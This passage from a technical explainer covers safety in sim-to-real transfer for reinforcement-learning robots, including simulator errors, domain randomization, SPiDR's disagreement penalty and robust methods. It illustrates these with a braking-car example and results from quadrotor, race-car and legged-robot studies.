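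They also mention two older examples from simulations. In one, a program that evolved virtual creatures to move around produced tall ones that fell over and somersaulted. In the other, agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek exploited the physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles. These behaviours were harmless because the agents stayed in simulation. Sliding along walls is more worrying because the simulator modelled collisions wrongly, and a safe robot needs to avoid collisions.

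### A quadrotor in two simulators

A more recent experiment separately measured how changing the simulator affects performance and safety. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, from October 2026, trained a policy to fly between cylindrical obstacles with a radius of 0.7 m. Unlike ordinary trial-and-error learning, its training program computed directly how each change to the policy would affect the simulated flight. But the finished policy is model-free, like the others.

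The researchers then ran the policy, without further training, in Gazebo, a second simulator with more detailed physics and a separate low-level flight controller. They compared 100 flights in each simulator and repeated a tenth of the test cases on a real quadrotor.

| Measure | Training simulator | Gazebo | Real flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following the intended velocity | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
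| Safety cost | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Mean deepest incursion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | None |

The policy's error in following its intended velocity was only 13% higher in Gazebo than in training, but the mean deepest incursion rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. Checking only the velocity error would have missed this. The paper suggests that the likely causes are noise that the training simulator left out and differences in how the low-level controller responds.

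The flight paths in the two simulators were about 37 cm apart, and the incursions were small compared with that. The policy could observe its distance from each obstacle and steer away, so most of the drift did no harm. The simulation lemma does not account for this kind of recovery.

The policy also had little room for error. In a larger test of 10,240 simulated flights, 5% came within 1.8 cm of an obstacle or entered one. An older method with a fixed collision penalty stayed at least 66.5 cm away in 95% of its flights. The new method's task cost was 31% lower, partly because it flew closer to the obstacles. An error of 19 mm matters much more with a 1.8 cm margin than with a 66.5 cm one.

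Some of the risk existed before the change of simulator. Training set a limit of 0.35 on the safety cost, and the policy exceeded it in both simulators, with more incursions in Gazebo.

The real flights are encouraging, but there were only about ten. If each flight had a 25% chance of an incursion, ten flights in a row would still be free of incursions about 6% of the time. On the separate 12-leg circuit described earlier, the real quadrotor intruded into one obstacle by up to 8 cm. The policy's obstacles were virtual cylinders, with physical objects standing in for them, and incursions were measured from the quadrotor's centre of mass. So even on a flight with no recorded incursion, a propeller could have touched a solid cylinder of the same size.

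### Adding a wider margin

The researchers propose training with larger obstacles to make up for the difference between simulators. If the policy's input gives each cylinder as 10 cm wider on every side than it really is, the policy should keep its distance from the larger cylinder, and a 97.1 mm incursion into it would stop just short of the real one. The researchers add that widening the obstacles can reduce the remaining violations without retraining, since the policy receives each obstacle's size as an input.

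This remedy is sensible and easy to apply, but the right size for the margin is hard to know. A margin based on the mean incursion would be too small for many flights. Even one based on the worst of 100 flights could be too small, because the next flight under the same conditions has about a 1% chance of a larger incursion. The 97.1 mm also comes from comparing two simulators, and both may leave out the same gust of wind.

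Margins also take up space. The narrowest gap on the real 12-leg circuit was 1.01 m wide. Adding 10 cm to the obstacles on both sides leaves 0.81 m for the quadrotor to fit through. In a crowded room, a large enough margin would leave the policy with no route to its goal.

A fixed margin works best when the simulator's error is roughly the same size everywhere, but the braking car's error varies with its speed and the road's friction. A car trained at a friction of 0.8 has to aim to stop 7.5 m before the obstacle to be safe at 0.5, which lowers its speed to 14.0 m/s. If it could see 40 m ahead instead of 20 m, it would drive faster and need a margin of 15 m. If the friction fell to 0.3, the car with the 7.5 m margin would need 33 m to stop and would crash. Choosing the margin requires an estimate of how slippery the road can get, and an engineer who has that estimate could also put it directly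 into the simulator.

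## Domain randomization and what it guarantees

Engineers may not know exactly how slippery a road will be, but they can often give a range, such as a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.9. Domain randomization trains the agent in thousands of simulators with different frictions from that range, so a policy that works only at 0.8 scores badly.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Engineers choose which simulator parameters to vary, and a probability distribution ν over their values. One complete set of values is written ξ.
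2. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a new ξ and keeps it fixed until the episode ends.
3. The learning algorithm pools the episodes from all the simulators and uses them to adjust a single policy.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) writes the goal as maximizing the policy's average reward over these draws. As and colleagues add a cost limit, which also applies to an average. The problem is then to

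maximize E_ξ[ J(π, p_ξ) ] over all policies π, subject to E_ξ[ C(π, p_ξ) ] ≤ d,

where p_ξ is the dynamics of the simulator with parameters ξ.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained simulated robots at four levels of randomization. In each simulator, they shifted every property away from its normal value by a random percentage within these limits:

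| Property | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% |
| Joint damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% |
| Motor strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% |
| Limb length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% |

How the program draws values within a range matters too. By default, the simulation toolkit Isaac Lab draws static friction (the grip before a surface slips) and dynamic friction (the grip while it slides) independently. Dynamic friction cannot exceed static friction, so the toolkit lowers any dynamic value that does to the static value. If both ranges are the same, half of the simulated surfaces therefore lose no grip when a wheel starts to slide. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a fix, which is to draw dynamic friction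 first and then static friction from the values above it.

Engineers can randomize how the simulated world looks or behaves. Visual randomization varies colours, textures and lighting. Hamed and colleagues trace it to Sadeghi and Levine's drone and to 2017 work by Josh Tobin and colleagues, which showed that policies could transfer to the real setting without training on images from it. Dynamics randomization varies properties such as mass and friction, and it became a standard method for robot control after 2018 work by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues. Neither can replace the other. The braking car, if trained on roads of every colour but always with a friction coefficient of 0.8, will still drive at 17.7 m/s in the rain.

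### What an average limit allows

Suppose the braking car trains with a friction drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.9, and the cost limit allows it to hit the obstacle on 10% of its approaches. One draw in ten falls below 0.45. The car therefore meets the limit if it can stop within 20 m at a friction of 0.45, which allows a speed of

√(2 × 0.45 × 9.81 × 20) = 13.3 m/s.

On a real road with a friction of 0.5, the car stops after 18.0 m. At 0.42 it needs 21.4 m and hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s, although training included frictions of 0.42. On that road it hits every obstacle that appears at the edge of its view, because the friction stays the same. The 10% crash rate is an average over the mix of simulators that the engineers chose, while the rate on any particular road is either 0% or 100%.

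Adding more safe roads to the mix can even make the car more dangerous. If the engineers extend the range from 0.4–0.9 to 0.4–1.2, a tenth of the draws fall below 0.48. The car then speeds up to 13.7 m/s and crashes on roads where it used to stop in time.

When the average cost is within the limit, at most one simulator in k can have a cost of k times the limit or more, because costs are never negative. With a limit of 0.1, a crash can be certain in up to a tenth of the simulators, and in the braking-car example it is certain in exactly a tenth.

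A *worst-case constraint* requires C(π, p_ξ) ≤ d for every ξ in the range. To meet it, the car must drive at 12.5 m/s so that it can stop in time at a friction of 0.4. That is only 6% slower, but training with the average limit would never produce this speed, because driving faster earns more reward and the resulting crashes stay within the limit.

Here, setting the average limit to zero would have the same effect, because the average cost is zero only if practically every cost is zero. But many real tasks carry some unavoidable risk, so no policy can meet a limit of zero on them.

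For one parameter, such as friction, the worst case is easy to find. With ten parameters, the range has 1,024 corners, and the most dangerous combination may not be at any of them. Methods with worst-case guarantees usually require engineers to change their training programs substantially, according to As and colleagues. They add that the problem is harder to solve because the simulator with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest reward.

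Neither limit covers roads outside the range. On ice with a friction of 0.2, the car needs 45 m to stop under the average limit and 40 m under the worst-case limit.

### A policy that can tell which simulator it is in

The car so far drives at one speed on every road. A car with a memory could do better. It could brake hard once on an empty stretch and record how quickly it slows down, which is 3.9 m/s² at a friction of 0.4 and 8.8 m/s² at 0.9. Then it could drive at 12.5 m/s on the slippery road and 18.8 m/s on the dry one. (A remembered friction is arguably a small piece of a carried world model.)

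*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory that treats the randomized simulators as a *latent* (hidden) *MDP*. Each episode uses one of M simulators, chosen at random, and the agent acts in it for H steps without being told which one it is. The best policy generally depends on everything that has happened so far in the episode, so it needs a memory. Engineers often use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.

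Their theorems limit a policy's *shortfall*, the difference between the reward it earns in the real world and the most that any policy could earn there. (Chen and colleagues call this the sim-to-real gap, but it compares two policies in one world, rather than one policy in two.) The theorems rest on three main assumptions:

- one of the simulators matches the real world exactly;
- in every simulator, the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average;
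- training finds the policy with the highest average reward.

Suppose first that any two simulators behave noticeably differently in at least one situation. Then the shortfall grows only about as fast as the cube of log H, because the agent can identify its simulator and act optimally from then on. Without that condition, the shortfall is at most a constant times

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

If H rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, this bound grows about tenfold, ignoring the logarithm, so the bound on loss per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of simulators, every policy has a shortfall of at least order √(DMH), so growth with √H is unavoidable in general. A policy without memory can do much worse, with a loss per step that never shrinks.

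The central step of the proof starts from the assumption that some policy has a shortfall of at most B in every simulator. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is also at most B. Its shortfalls across all M simulators therefore add up to at most MB. None of them is negative, so the shortfall in the real world is at most MB.

The factor M comes from averaging, since the whole loss could fall on the one simulator that happens to be real. For a continuous range, the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one takes the place of 1/M. *Physical AI* similarly warns that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

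### Why the theory says little about crashes

The assumption that the agent can always get back to any state is reasonable for a robot arm moving between positions, but it rules out permanent damage. Chen and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. The agent starts with M possible actions. One leads to a reward at every later step, and the others lead to dead ends with no reward. Which action is the good one differs between simulators, and the agent gets no clue before it chooses, so it guesses wrong with probability 1 − 1/M. Memory doesn't help, because the agent learns which simulator it is in only after it is stuck.

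A crash that wrecks the car is a dead end of this kind, because the car can't learn from it that the road is icy and then slow down for the next obstacle.

The theorems apply if the car can recover from a crash, but they bound lost reward, not cost. A crash followed by a quick recovery loses at most about D steps of reward, which is negligible over a long run. A policy could therefore have a tiny shortfall even if it identified every slippery road by crashing on it once.

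### Fitting the distribution to real recordings

Instead of guessing a range, engineers can use recordings from the real machine. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that starts from N recorded transitions, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. It chooses the distribution ν that maximizes

Σᵢ log E_ξ∼ν[ p_ξ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ].

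For each transition, the expression in brackets is the probability that a simulator assigns to what actually happened next. The method averages this probability over simulators drawn from ν, so it favours distributions that make the recordings likely. Fickinger and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution and fit both its mean and its spread.

They prove that as the recordings accumulate, the centre of the distribution approaches the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero, so more than half of the probability eventually lies within any chosen distance of the truth. That would help with Chen and colleagues' bound for continuous ranges, which divides by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. Once that probability exceeds a half, the division at most doubles the bound.

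The proof doesn't give the number of recordings needed, and it requires recordings that reveal the parameters. The second requirement is a serious problem for safety. In the simple braking model, a car that never slows by more than 2 m/s² behaves identically at frictions of 0.3 and 0.9, so a narrow distribution around 0.8 and a wide one from 0.3 to 0.9 explain its recordings equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the method converges only to the set of distributions that fit the data equally well. More recordings of gentle driving would not narrow that set, and the method might still return the narrow distribution around 0.8.

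The main result also assumes that one true set of parameters exists and lies within the simulator's range. This assumption fails for a road whose friction changes with the weather. If the simulator leaves something out, the method converges to the setting that best fits the recordings, which may not be safe.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly compares averaging with worst-case design. In the systems it studies, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. The "cost" measures deviation from a target and control effort, not unsafe events. An engineer uses N experiments to estimate the system's parameters and a region that probably contains the true ones. The engineer can then design a controller for the single best estimate, minimize the average cost over the region (domain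 randomization), or guard against the worst system in it (robust control).

With plenty of data, the excess cost of domain randomization shrinks as 1/N, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. The bound for robust control also shrinks as 1/N, but with a larger constant, probably because robust control is overly conservative. With little data, robust control does better because it can keep the system stable even when the estimates are rough.

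*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026) states that all known bounds on the gap under domain randomization require a finite set of actions. Fujinami and colleagues' result is an exception, but it covers only linear systems. The scarcity of emergency recordings is an argument for worst-case design where safety is concerned, but only a suggestive one, because most robots are not linear.

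### How wide the range should be

A range that is too narrow leaves out the real road, while one that is too wide makes the policy overly cautious. If the engineers include ice and use frictions from 0.1 to 0.9, the 10% limit slows the car from 13.3 to 8.4 m/s, or about 30 km/h. A worst-case limit slows it to 6.3 m/s. A wide range may also make the task impossible. If the task requires the car to average 12 m/s, no policy without a memory can stop in time at frictions below 0.37.

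Randomizing over a wider range doesn't reliably improve transfer, even when the range covers the test conditions. Hamed and colleagues compared three learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks. They tested the policies, without further training, in 15 simulators close to the normal settings and 15 further away. The broad and extensive ranges covered the more distant simulators, but policies trained on them did not consistently beat those trained on narrower ranges. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrow range did well in the distant simulators, although that range included none of them. They suggest that a broad range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less practice for each set of conditions.

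One of the three algorithms, TD-MPC2, plans with a learned model, and randomization affected it much as it did the other two. The experiment measured reward, not safety. The results also cover only the best training run for each setting, which probably makes transfer look more reliable than it is.

Evidence from particular robots is mixed too. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid's error in following its commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s after training with a narrow randomization range, 0.20 m/s with an intermediate one and 0.27 m/s with a wide one. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* reports an informal observation that randomizing the actuator gains, which set how strongly the motors respond, had no clear effect on real-world success.

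The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties as accurately as is practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also warns that unrealistic combinations of parameters can teach a policy to ignore differences that matter.

Another option is to give the policy less to learn. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) applies this approach to reducing vibration in the parts that carry a car engine's torque to its wheels. A conventional controller, designed from a simple model, provides most of the control, and the learned policy adds a correction of limited size. In simulation, the combination performed more consistently than either part alone, and it then ran on a physical test bench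 without further tuning.

They also prove a limit on how far the system can stray. This limit depends on the learned policy only through the largest correction the policy is allowed to make, so engineers can calculate the limit in advance, however badly the policy has learned. The proof still requires a reasonably good conventional controller, which is easier to provide for a vibrating shaft than for a car in traffic.

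### Widening the range automatically

Training programs can also set the range automatically. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) used *automatic domain randomization*, which starts with no randomization and widens the ranges as the policy improves. In a sim-to-sim test, where a second simulator stood in for the real world, the policy reached good performance much sooner than policies trained on a fixed range from the start. Wider fixed ranges took longer to train on. OpenAI's researchers suspected that a hard enough task with a wide enough range would be impossible to learn from scratch.

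*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that large randomization made training diverge. It starts widening the ranges only after the policy succeeds often enough in evaluation. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) turns this idea into an explicit optimization problem. It spreads the distribution as widely as possible while keeping the policy's success rate at or above a chosen level, α.

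These methods make wide ranges easier to learn, but they stop widening the range when the policy can't handle more. Suppose the braking car must drive at 12 m/s or faster, α is 90%, and the program lowers the bottom of a friction range that ends at 0.9. The program will stop at about 0.31, because a tenth of the draws are then too slippery for any car at that speed. It would stop there whether the real roads were always dry or icy all winter. The finished policy would also crash in a tenth of its simulators, just as it could under an average cost limit.

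Lowering α allows a wider range, and *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* notes that the resulting policy sometimes performs better in unfamiliar conditions. Accepting more failures for more variety is reasonable when a failure is a dropped cube, but much harder to justify when it is a collision.

Nobody seems to have counted how often randomized policies fail across many projects, and published demonstrations are a poor guide because teams have little reason to write up failures. When As and colleagues checked a cost limit on real hardware, policies trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded it on both the race car and the four-legged robot, although they had met it in simulation.

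## Penalizing what the simulators disagree about

One response to those violations is to randomize over a wider range, which As and colleagues tried with a simulated race car. They first varied a throttle setting, which controls how fast the car can drive, between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to 0.1–0.9. The policies still exceeded the cost limit in the test simulator.

Their own method, SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization), keeps the randomized simulators but penalizes the agent wherever their predictions differ. This pushes the policy towards situations where the simulators agree. The penalty makes the policy safer if agreement is a sign that the simulators are right.

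### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR starts from the distance-based version of the simulation lemma, which uses the *Wasserstein distance*, D. This is the smallest average distance the simulated next states would have to move to match the real ones.

With p for the real dynamics and p_ξ for a randomized simulator, As and colleagues prove that

C(π, p) ≤ E_ξ[ C(π, p_ξ) ] + E_ξ E_(s,a)[ γL/(1 − γ) × D(p_ξ, p)(s, a) ].

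The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which ordinary domain randomization keeps below the limit d. The second term bounds how far that average can fall below the real cost. Its inner average covers the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in simulation. The constant L bounds how much the policy's future cost can change per unit of distance between states.

Suppose γ is 0.99, moving the robot by one metre changes its future cost by at most 1, and every simulated step ends 1 mm from the real one. The real cost is then at most 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1, above the simulated cost.

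The bound requires future cost to change smoothly with the state. The braking car violates this assumption, because the cost is 0 if it stops 1 mm short of the obstacle and 1 if it touches it. Random variation in the dynamics can smooth out this jump, and so can a cost that depends on severity. In their race-car task, As and colleagues based the collision cost on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch had a very low cost.

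### Turning the bound into a penalty

The second term is an average over steps, so a training program can charge it one step at a time. As and colleagues define a penalized cost,

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL/(1 − γ) × max_ξ D(p_ξ, p)(s, a),

which uses the distance for the worst simulator. They prove that a policy whose average penalized cost is within d also has a real cost within d. (The factor 1/(1 − γ) is more than the proof needs, since adding up the penalty over a whole run supplies that factor anyway. The excess makes the policy more cautious.)

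Unlike an ordinary average limit, this one covers the road that happens to be real.

But nobody can compute this penalty, because it depends on the unknown real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with λv, which the program adds to c at each step. To find v, the program has n simulators with different parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. It then calculates the variance of the predictions for each component of the state, such as a position or a joint angle, and adds up the variances. Engineers choose the weight λ, which is separate from the multiplier that primal-dual training adjusts.

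The full procedure is as follows:

1. Draw N simulators to run the policy in. For each of them, draw n more for comparison.
2. Let the policy choose an action. The main simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost c.
3. Have each of the n comparison simulators predict the next state from the same starting point.
4. Compute v from those predictions and record c + λv as the cost.
5. Continue the episode from the main simulator's next state and discard the other predictions.
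6. Train the policy on the recorded steps with any CMDP algorithm, such as CRPO or a primal-dual method.

Only steps 3 and 4 differ from ordinary domain randomization. They depend on the reversible access that simulators offer, which lets a program put eight simulated robots into exactly the same stumble. In tests on three walking and running robots, the extra predictions from up to 32 comparison simulators made training only slightly longer.

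Suppose the braking car trains this way with frictions from 0.4 to 0.9. At 12.5 m/s, it can stop within 20 m by braking at 0.4 g. Every simulated road has enough grip for that, so the simulators agree and v is zero. To drive faster, the car would have to brake harder, and the slippery simulators would predict less slowing than the others. With a heavy penalty, the best speed is therefore close to 12.5 m/s, which is the best speed under a worst-case limit. With a very light penalty, the car could still drive at 13 m/s and crash on the most slippery 6% of roads.

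### Where practice departs from the proof

The safety guarantee holds for λv only if λv is at least as large as the penalty it replaces. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

max_ξ D(p_ξ, p)(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where C₁ to C₄ don't depend on the state or action and vary only slowly with n. The last two terms shrink as n grows. The number ε limits how far the real dynamics can be from the mixture of all the simulators, and adding simulators from the same range does not reduce it.

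The proof measures ε with the KL divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can reach states that every simulator rules out. Assuming that ε is small therefore excludes some of the most serious simulator errors.

The penalty λv also has no separate term for ε. A larger λ can make up for this, but only if v is above zero. This is why As and colleagues assume that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, an assumption they consider mild because many real systems are noisy. It fails for the braking car's simulators, because friction makes no difference while the car holds its speed or brakes gently.

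On a poster about SPiDR, As and colleagues call disagreement between simulators "a good heuristic". The description is fair, since v is only loosely related to the distance in the proof. Because v is a variance, halving the gaps between predictions divides it by four. It also adds metres to radians as if they were the same unit, so rescaling one measurement can change what the penalty discourages.

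To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend measuring the typical size of v in simulation and starting with values of λ that make λv about as large as the highest cost of a single step. They then test policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ, and reduce λ until the measured cost is close to the limit.

If the first λ is large enough, the first real run is safe, and later runs give up some of the safety margin for better performance. No policy learns from real data, but the engineers use real runs to choose between policies. The claim of safety without real testing therefore applies only to the first, most cautious policy.

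If λ is very large, the agent may avoid places that are safe but hard to simulate, and the theorem doesn't bound how much reward it loses. In a task where a cart must balance a pole, v was highest near the upright position, where the pole needs to be. If λ is too large, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit.

### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

The real race car had to reach a goal without leaving the arena or hitting tyres placed as obstacles. The Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands without moving any joint beyond 75% of its limit, since its legs can hit each other if the joints move too far.

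SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both machines, which ordinary domain randomization failed to do. As and colleagues got the same result on the Go1 with a different learning algorithm.

The added caution did not noticeably reduce performance. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR got more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the goal.

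As and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the car, training with ordinary domain randomization but lowering the cost limit in simulation, first to 7.5 and then to 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the original limit. With a limit of 0, training found no policy that met it, even in simulation. A lower limit also applies the same caution everywhere, while SPiDR applies more where the simulators disagree.

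These results are encouraging for average cost, but five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1 are too few to show much about rare accidents. The Go1's limit was on joint angles, so meeting it does not show that the robot avoids people or furniture. The car, like the quadrotor in the earlier test, relied on a motion-capture system to track its position.

In sim-to-sim tests on six tasks, policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in a second simulator, while those trained with ordinary domain randomization exceeded it every time. As and colleagues also varied the number of comparison simulators from 1 to 128 in three of these tasks. With eight or more, the cost stayed within the limit in all three.

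They could also compare λv with the actual increase in cost between the two simulators. The penalty was larger than the increase in all six tasks, but only barely for a walking humanoid. Engineers can't make this comparison before a real release, because they don't yet know the real cost.

### Errors that every simulator shares

Disagreement can reveal an error only if some simulators make it and others don't. For example, tyres can lose grip when they overheat. If none of the simulators models tyre temperature, they will make a *shared error* by all predicting the same wrong stopping distance after several laps of hard cornering.

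Suppose the braking car drives at 12.5 m/s and tries to brake at 0.4 g, but overheating has reduced its tyre friction to 0.35. It needs about 23 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. The simulators agreed throughout this manoeuvre, so v was zero and a larger λ would have made no difference. Extending the friction range down to 0.3 would have helped, even without a model of tyre temperature, but the engineers would have needed a reason to expect such low friction.

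As and colleagues use an example against ordinary domain randomization that also shows how little v can reveal about an error all the simulators share. In one version, the agent chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state with a permanent cost. In every simulator, the probability of reaching that state is 60% for the first action and 50% for the second. In reality, the probabilities are 70% and 60%, and the cost limit allows 60%. The first action earns more reward, so an agent trained with domain randomization chooses it and breaks the limit.

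All the simulators in this example are identical, so v measures only chance. It is 0.24 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, so the first action looks slightly more predictable even though it is more dangerous. The penalty can still enforce safety by using up part of the cost limit, but the simulators give no basis for choosing its size.

The best reply to this objection comes from the simulated version of the race-car task. Every training simulator used a simplified car model that left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground, while the test simulator included tyre forces and a more detailed motor. The training simulators therefore shared an error, yet SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the limit.

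The simulators probably disagreed most about fast or aggressive driving, which is also when tyre forces matter most. By discouraging that kind of driving, SPiDR would have reduced the harm from the missing tyre forces, even though its penalty could not measure them. The other tasks offer similar evidence. For instance, every simulated cart had the same pole length during training, but the test varied it.

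This protection works only if the shared error matters in the same situations as the randomized parameters. That is plausible for many mechanical errors, since fast and forceful movements tend to magnify all of them. It is much less likely for the glass door that Sadeghi and Levine's drone hit. The drone was flying normally, and simulators with different masses and motor strengths would all have predicted a clear path.

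Engineers can do better if they know what a simulator leaves out. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study policies that train on a simplified model. Their quadrotor's training model assumes that the aircraft takes up any commanded tilt at once, whereas a real quadrotor needs a separate controller to reach it. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, they prove that it stays safe in the full system with probability at least

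1 − δ − L_T(e₀ + βD_T)/(1 − α).

Here e₀ is the initial tilt error, D_T is an upper bound on how much the commands change over the whole flight, and α and β describe how well the controller follows those commands. L_T measures how strongly a tilt error affects the quadrotor's movement. If δ is 0.01 and the last term is 0.02, the quadrotor stays safe with probability at least 97%.

Unlike v, this bound can cover an error that is the same in every simulator. But engineers have to identify the missing part and measure how well the controller compensates for it. The proof also assumes that the rest of the model is exactly right.

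### Planning for the worst case

A *robust CMDP* requires the policy to meet its safety constraint even under the worst case in a set of possible dynamics, called an *uncertainty set*. If the real dynamics belong to the set, the policy is safe in reality. The guarantee is clear, and there is no penalty weight to tune, but the policy earns less reward because it must also be safe under dynamics that may never occur. The guarantee is lost if the simulators share an error that puts the real dynamics outside the set.

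Some methods find the worst member of the set by solving a separate optimization problem, while others train an adversary to search for harmful dynamics. As and colleagues say that two methods from 2024 have proofs that training reaches a safe policy, but they consider this kind of optimization harder to scale than domain randomization.

RAMU, by James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman, is a more practical robust method. It trains in a single simulator and estimates costs and rewards with a formula that gives more weight to bad outcomes under other possible dynamics. It has no formal safety guarantee, according to As and colleagues, but it performed about as well as SPiDR in four standard simulated tasks.

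On the real Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials (plus or minus 4.8 percentage points). This is weak evidence against robust methods in general, because As and colleagues trained RAMU without domain randomization, following its published version. They think this is the main reason it failed, and they suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization could work better.

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) disturb the agent's actions instead of the simulator's parameters. They first train a *guide*, a policy that learns to move around safely without a task. During training, random noise or an adversary alters the guide's actions, which has a similar effect to a change in mass or friction. The guide then helps a second policy, the *student*, learn a task in an environment with different dynamics.

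They prove that a guide will be safe in the new environment if it is safe under all dynamics within some distance δ of the training simulator's. The proof assumes that the possible new dynamics are bounded and that the guide can observe everything relevant to safety. The theorem doesn't determine how much noise is needed to achieve a given δ, and a policy that is safe across the whole range may not exist.

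In the experiments, a simulated robot had to avoid hazards in three environments. Zubia and colleagues tested each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, from half to one and a half times their normal values. The table shows the highest expected cost across those combinations for guides trained without noise and guides whose actions were 29% random noise.

| Environment | Cost limit | No noise | 29% noise |
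|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 |

Noise helped greatly in the first two environments, but only the first guide stayed within its limit. In the third, the guide did worse with noise. Each figure comes from one batch of guides, so Zubia and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about the best noise level. Noise reduced the guides' reward only slightly.

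They then used the noise-trained guide from the second environment to help a student learn with a heavy robot and low friction. From the start of training, the student incurred almost no excess cost. In each episode, however, the guide takes over only after the student has incurred some cost. That works for a robot that drifts into a marked hazard zone, but it would be too late for a car whose first cost is a collision.

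### Adjusting caution after deployment

All these policies have to be cautious enough for every system they might encounter. A policy that could identify the real system could become less cautious over time. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, May 2026) proposes a method that does this without retraining the policy.

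During training, a neural network learns to summarize recent experience as a short list of numbers that describes the current environment. Another network predicts a range of possible future costs for each action. After deployment, the program averages the highest predicted costs for each action and, if the average is above the limit, adjusts the action to lower it. As the agent gathers experience, the program includes more of the lower predictions, which makes the agent less cautious.

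Han and Feng prove that the real cost stays within the limit if this caution reduces cost by at least as much as errors in the summary could increase it. The proof assumes that:

- the real environment falls within the randomized range;
- the policy meets the limit in every training environment;
- cost changes smoothly as the summary changes.

They also show that a suitable level of caution exists once the agent has gathered enough experience. This result does not cover the first moments after deployment, so the program has to rely on a level of caution calibrated in simulation.

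They compared the method with SPiDR and three others in two simulated tasks. One was navigation with hazards and movable vases, and the other was controlling a car's speed in traffic. The table gives average results over 64 new simulated environments.

| Method | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Navigation reward | Driving cost (limit 20) | Driving reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Feng | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 364.9 |
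| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 279.9 |
| Domain randomization | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405.3 |
| Training against altered observations | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366.0 |
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284.4 |

Han and Feng's method was the only one to stay within both limits, and it earned more reward than SPiDR in both tasks. But it earned about 40% less reward than domain randomization in the navigation task and about 10% less in the driving task. An average over 64 environments can also hide violations in some of them.

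SPiDR exceeded the navigation limit here, but it stayed within the limit when As and colleagues tested it on a version of the same task. The two groups used different test environments and learning algorithms, and a larger λ might have changed the result. The different results show that SPiDR's safety depends on how engineers set it up, even in a standard benchmark.

In the braking car, becoming less cautious over time could be dangerous. The proof assumes that the summary becomes accurate as experience accumulates, but a cautious car brakes gently and so learns almost nothing about friction. If the program reduces caution according to the amount of experience, as in Han and Feng's method, the car could speed up without knowing how slippery the road is.

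The method also assumes that the environment stays the same after deployment. Han and Feng leave sudden changes, such as driving from dry pavement onto ice, to future work. A car that had spent an hour on a dry road would already be driving less cautiously when it reached the ice.

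## Testing a simulator-trained policy before release

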